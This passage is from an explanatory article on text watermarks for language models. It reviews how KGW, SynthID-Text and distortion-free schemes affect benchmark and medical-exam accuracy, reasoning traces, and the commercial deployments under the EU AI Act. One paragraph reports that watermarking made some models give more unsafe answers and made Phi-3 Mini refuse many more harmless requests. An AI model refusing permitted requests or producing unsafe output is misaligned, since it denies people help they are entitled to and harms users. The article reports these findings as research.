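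DROP also produced the strangest result among the main models: Mistral 7B scored 29% higher with the KGW watermark than without it, a normalized score of 1.29. Ajith and colleagues don't explain this. F1 penalizes superfluous words, so the watermark may have raised the score by making Mistral stop sooner. The result distorts comparisons of averages. Over nine datasets, a score of 1.29 instead of 0.90 raises the average by 0.04, twice the difference between KGW and EWD on LLaMA 7B.

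## How researchers and AI companies have answered

Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal of the study by Ajith and colleagues. Later researchers have tested newer models and other subjects, and the AI companies that now watermark their text have mostly turned to a different kind of watermark.

Some citations overstate the result. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) cites the study and another paper for a 10 to 20% loss of accuracy on downstream tasks. The study reported that range only for classification with fixed labels, and it measured the drop in the models' margin over guessing, not in their accuracy.

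### Later tests on general tasks

In *SoK*, a review of the field, Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested six watermarks on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. KGW and three other schemes lowered scores by at most 2.3 percentage points on any of four models. Two of those models, OPT and Falcon, scored about 25% even without a watermark, which is what guessing would produce, so a watermark could lower their scores very little. KGW lowered LLaMA 2 7B's score from 46.7% to 44.5%. That drop is a tenth of the model's margin over guessing, close to what Ajith and colleagues found. Mistral 7B's score fell by only 0.3 points, or 1% of its margin.

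SIR did far worse, reducing LLaMA 2 to 27.9% and Mistral from 58.9% to 20.9%. Dang and colleagues partly blame their use of a ready-made SIR model that they had not tuned for the task. A model that always gave the same letter would still score about 25%, so Mistral's result suggests that some of its outputs were not valid answers. SIR was also the worst scheme in the 2024 study, but these results are poor evidence of how much a well-configured SIR would reduce performance.

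*DenMark* (2026), which presents a watermark for diffusion language models, reports a larger loss for KGW. These models fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. An adapted version of KGW lowered the average score of one such model, LLaDA 1.5 8B, from 70.6% to 63.0% on four benchmarks. The model's margin over guessing shrank by 29% on MMLU and by 8% on HellaSwag.

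The study's warning about perplexity has had a clearer influence than its figures for performance loss. *OpenStamp* cites the warning as its reason for testing on BoolQ, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge's science questions, where its new watermark made no statistically detectable difference to LLaMA 2 7B's performance. Danish Pruthi is an author of both papers, so *OpenStamp* is not independent support for the warning. But *VOW* (2026), which presents another watermark, reaches the same conclusion. Every scheme in its comparison lowered mathematics and programming scores by amounts that perplexity did not fully capture.

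The figures from Dang and colleagues show that a watermark's effect on perplexity can differ greatly from its effect on MMLU score. EXP, a scheme that alters only the random draw, raised Mistral's perplexity from 3.5 to 33.6 but lowered its MMLU score by only 0.2 points. KGW raised LLaMA 2's perplexity only from 3.6 to 4.5 but lowered its MMLU score by 2.2 points.

### Medical answers

In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026) tested five watermarks on 18 models with medical exam questions. Eleven models read only text and answered 2,000 four-option MedQA questions from US licensing exams. The other seven answered 2,000 five-option questions with images such as X-rays. All the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing a letter, and the text-only models that followed this format typically wrote 250 to 450 words.

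For most combinations of model and watermark, accuracy stayed within the margin of error of the unwatermarked score. This is probably because, once the reasoning is written, the model assigns almost all the probability to one answer letter. Accuracy also misses false statements in explanations that still end with the right choice.

The researchers had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, check the explanations for defects such as invented terms, misused terms and contradictions. They set each watermark to the weakest strength that reached a detection rate of 99% at 1% false positives. On Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, a strengthened version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text watermark lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points but raised the rate of correct answers with flawed reasoning from 11.4% to 26.3%. The KGW watermark raised that rate by 9.5 points.

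Some of the errors would be hard for a layperson to notice. Watermarked models wrote "Pentaprazole" for the stomach drug pantoprazole and "plutonium channels" for potassium channels. On Lingshu 7B, a medical model that reads images, the strengthened SynthID-Text added 39 invented terms per 100 questions to a baseline of 1.5.

Phi-4 and Lingshu were among the most affected models. The general-purpose LLaMA 3.1 70B remained stable, and its flawed but correct answers rose by 1.2 points under the same watermark. Size alone did not protect a model, since two medical models with 70 billion parameters lost much of their accuracy.

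The findings also depend on the automatic judge. A physician who did not know which answers had a watermark checked 650 samples. The physician's counts of invented terms matched the judge's well, with a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For misused terms the kappa was 0.42, so those counts are less reliable.

Rieff and colleagues tested how a small change can spoil a long explanation by giving models the beginning of an answer that pointed toward a wrong diagnosis. Watermarked models followed the false lead more often than unwatermarked ones, and their accuracy was 14 to 25 points lower. This result fits Ye and colleagues' finding that errors accumulate, although the experiment used only three questions.

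Perplexity again did not predict the drop in task performance. One of the five schemes, PPL, limits how much the watermark may raise log-perplexity at each token. Even with that limit set to zero, the accuracy of the medical model UltraMedical 70B fell from 86.6% to 80.2%.

The most practical result concerns reasoning models, which write a long trace, usually hidden from the user, before the answer. When KGW with δ = 5 watermarked both the trace and the answer, the output of four such models grew by 36 to 69%, as they kept returning to points they had already settled. Qwen 3.5 27B's accuracy fell from 94.6 to 77.1%. When KGW watermarked only the answer, accuracy was 94.1%, the watermark was still detected in 98.8% of answers, and reasoning quality did not measurably change.

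Users normally copy only the answer, so a provider loses little by leaving the reasoning trace unwatermarked. Exam questions favor this approach, however, because the model reaches its diagnosis before the watermarked text begins. In a translation or a report, the watermark is applied to the work itself and could still lower its quality.

### Distortion-free watermarks

Unlike KGW, a distortion-free watermark changes only the source of randomness for drawing each token. The program computes a number from the secret key and the last few tokens, and uses it in place of an ordinary random number. Averaged over random keys, every token keeps its original probability.

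The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed such a method in 2022. For each candidate token i, with probability pᵢ, a hash function produces a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. The program then chooses the token with the largest value of

rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

If the key is random, the quantity −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate pᵢ. The scheme chooses the token with the shortest waiting time, which is token i with probability exactly pᵢ. The detector recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). This sum averages 1 per token in ordinary text and more in watermarked text, where tokens tend to have a high r.

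Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 60% and "large" 40%, and the hash produces 0.5 for "big" and 0.7 for "large". The scores are then 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.32 for "big" and 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41 for "large", so the program writes "large". Across different keys, the program would write "big" 60% of the time. But whenever the key, the preceding tokens and the probabilities are the same as here, it writes "large".

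The guarantee therefore holds on average over keys, while a company may use one key for all its customers. The choices still balance out over many different contexts, because each context gives new numbers, but a repeated context gives the same numbers, so the choices there do not balance out.

This matters for tasks with one-word answers, where performance fell most in the 2024 study. If 0.5 and 0.7 are instead assigned to "Yes" and "No" after a prompt that ends in "Answer:", the program answers "Yes" only when the model gives it at least 1.9 times the probability of "No". The same threshold applies to every question with that ending. For 11% of keys, "Yes" must be at least 8.4 times as likely as "No". KGW imposes an equally large handicap for 9% of keys at LLaMA 7B's moderate setting.

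An implementation can avoid this problem by computing the hash only from tokens the model has written. In the version Rieff and colleagues used, the first four tokens of each answer carry no watermark, so a one-word answer is unaffected.

### SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) presented SynthID-Text, which chooses each token in a knockout tournament. The program draws candidates from the model's probabilities, allowing repeats, and pairs them off. In each round, a hash of the key and the last four tokens gives every token in the vocabulary a new score of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score in each pair advances, and ties are broken at random. The winner of the last round, usually the thirtieth, becomes the next token.

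Thirty rounds would require about a billion candidates, so software can calculate the effect of each round on the probabilities instead. With two competitors per match, a token with probability p and score g has a new probability of

p(1 + g − G),

where G is the total probability of all tokens that scored 1. In the 60/40 example, the probability of "big" rises to 84% if only "big" scores 1, falls to 36% if only "large" does, and stays at 60% in the two cases where they tie. All four cases are equally likely, and their average is 60%.

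Using more than two competitors makes the watermark easier to detect but breaks this balance. If a correct token has a probability of 95% and a wrong one 5%, the wrong token's average probability after one round is still 5% with two competitors but rises to 8.2% with five. This is because a rare token that scores 1 has more chances to enter a match and win it. Further rounds add to the effect.

The strengthened version that Rieff and colleagues tested on Phi-4 had five competitors. Their MedQA results show how much the setting matters:

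| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Two competitors: accuracy (detection rate) | Strongest reported setting: accuracy (detection rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.2% | 69.5% (91%) | 68.8% (100%) |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 71.7% (86%) | 48.4% (100%) |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.5% | 81.2% (48%) | 79.3% (99%) |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 91.0% | 89.8% (38%) | 90.3% (93%) |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 73.8% | 75.9% (23%) | 59.2% (93%) |
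| UltraMedical 70B | 86.6% | 87.0% (67%) | 63.1% (99%) |

With two competitors, accuracy moved by about two points at most, in either direction, but detection failed for more than half of the answers from three of the six models. The paper's figures for LLaMA 3.1 8B conflict, so the size of its loss is uncertain. The drop at the strongest setting is 24 points here but only 2 in the separate check of the explanations.

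Dathathri and colleagues mask repeated contexts. If the last four tokens have already preceded a watermarked choice in the current response, the program makes the next choice with ordinary randomness. This prevents one biased choice from recurring throughout a long answer, where it could cause loops.

In the usual configuration, the program clears the list of used contexts when the response ends. It therefore tends to make the same choices each time it answers the same prompt. The formula above implies that, after thirty rounds, two responses would differ on the 60/40 choice at most about 10% of the time, compared with 48% under ordinary sampling. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge this loss of variety. Keeping the list for longer would reduce the loss but make the watermark harder to detect and the computation more complex.

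Their main evidence on quality comes from Google's Gemini chatbot. They sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and compared users' ratings of about 20 million responses with and without the watermark. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favored the watermark, but neither was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared Gemma 7B's watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions, and their ratings showed no significant difference in correctness or four other qualities. Automated benchmarks also showed no significant difference.

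The Gemini test rules out a decline that many users would notice. It is much weaker evidence about errors such as a wrong date or drug name, because users who do not spot an error have no reason to press thumbs-down. Tests with known answers are better at detecting such errors, and *ArcMark* (2026) adds one for another distortion-free watermark. Scores with the watermark closely matched those without it in programming and on SQuADv2, one of the datasets in the 2024 study.

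DipMark, a distortion-free scheme, did the least damage in the medical tests, but with one fixed key it still raised Phi-4's rate of correct but flawed answers by a statistically significant 3.6 points. Verma and colleagues found that both KGW and Aaronson's method made some models, such as Qwen2 7B, give more unsafe answers, and made Phi-3 Mini refuse many more harmless requests. The team largely restored safety and helpfulness by generating two to four watermarked answers and keeping the one a separate model rated highest.

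### Watermarks in commercial models

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way. The rule took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems and, as the law firm Bristows explains, on December 2 for systems already on the market. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the European Commission has confirmed as adequate, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026).

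Anthropic signed the code in July 2026 and described Claude's watermark on August 14 in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic says it has no practical effect on the quality or content of Claude's answers, and cites as evidence Google's two studies with users and raters and its own internal tests, for which it gives no figures. It does not cite results on tasks with known answers.

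The announcement also leaves out the settings, including the number of competitors per match. But Anthropic says the watermark changes only the source of the randomness, which fits the two-competitor version. So the damage that Rieff and colleagues found with five competitors may not occur in Claude. They also tested only models with publicly available weights, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

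Anthropic says that the watermark does not apply where only one answer is correct, as after "2 + 2 =", but this holds only when the model is nearly certain. If the model gives the right date a probability of 70% and a wrong one 30%, the watermark affects which one it writes. A distortion-free scheme does not make the wrong date more likely on average, but with a fixed key it can make the same mistake recur in answers that share a context.

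By early December, Anthropic's watermark covered all the Claude models listed in the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. It applies worldwide, including when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The watermark may be unreliable for six older models if a developer changes the sampling settings. Only approved organizations, such as regulators, researchers and some businesses, can use the detector.

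Google had adopted the distortion-free version of SynthID-Text for Gemini by October 2024. OpenAI acted later. According to Dang and colleagues, it had built a watermark for ChatGPT but held it back, partly because feedback suggested that people might use the service less.

On October 5, 2026, OpenAI announced a change of course in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. It planned to watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex over the following weeks, starting in the EU, and to offer the watermark to API customers worldwide, Sharma (2026) reported in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*. OpenAI says its method, textGrain, "matched or exceeded" alternatives such as SynthID-Text, according to a report from The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).
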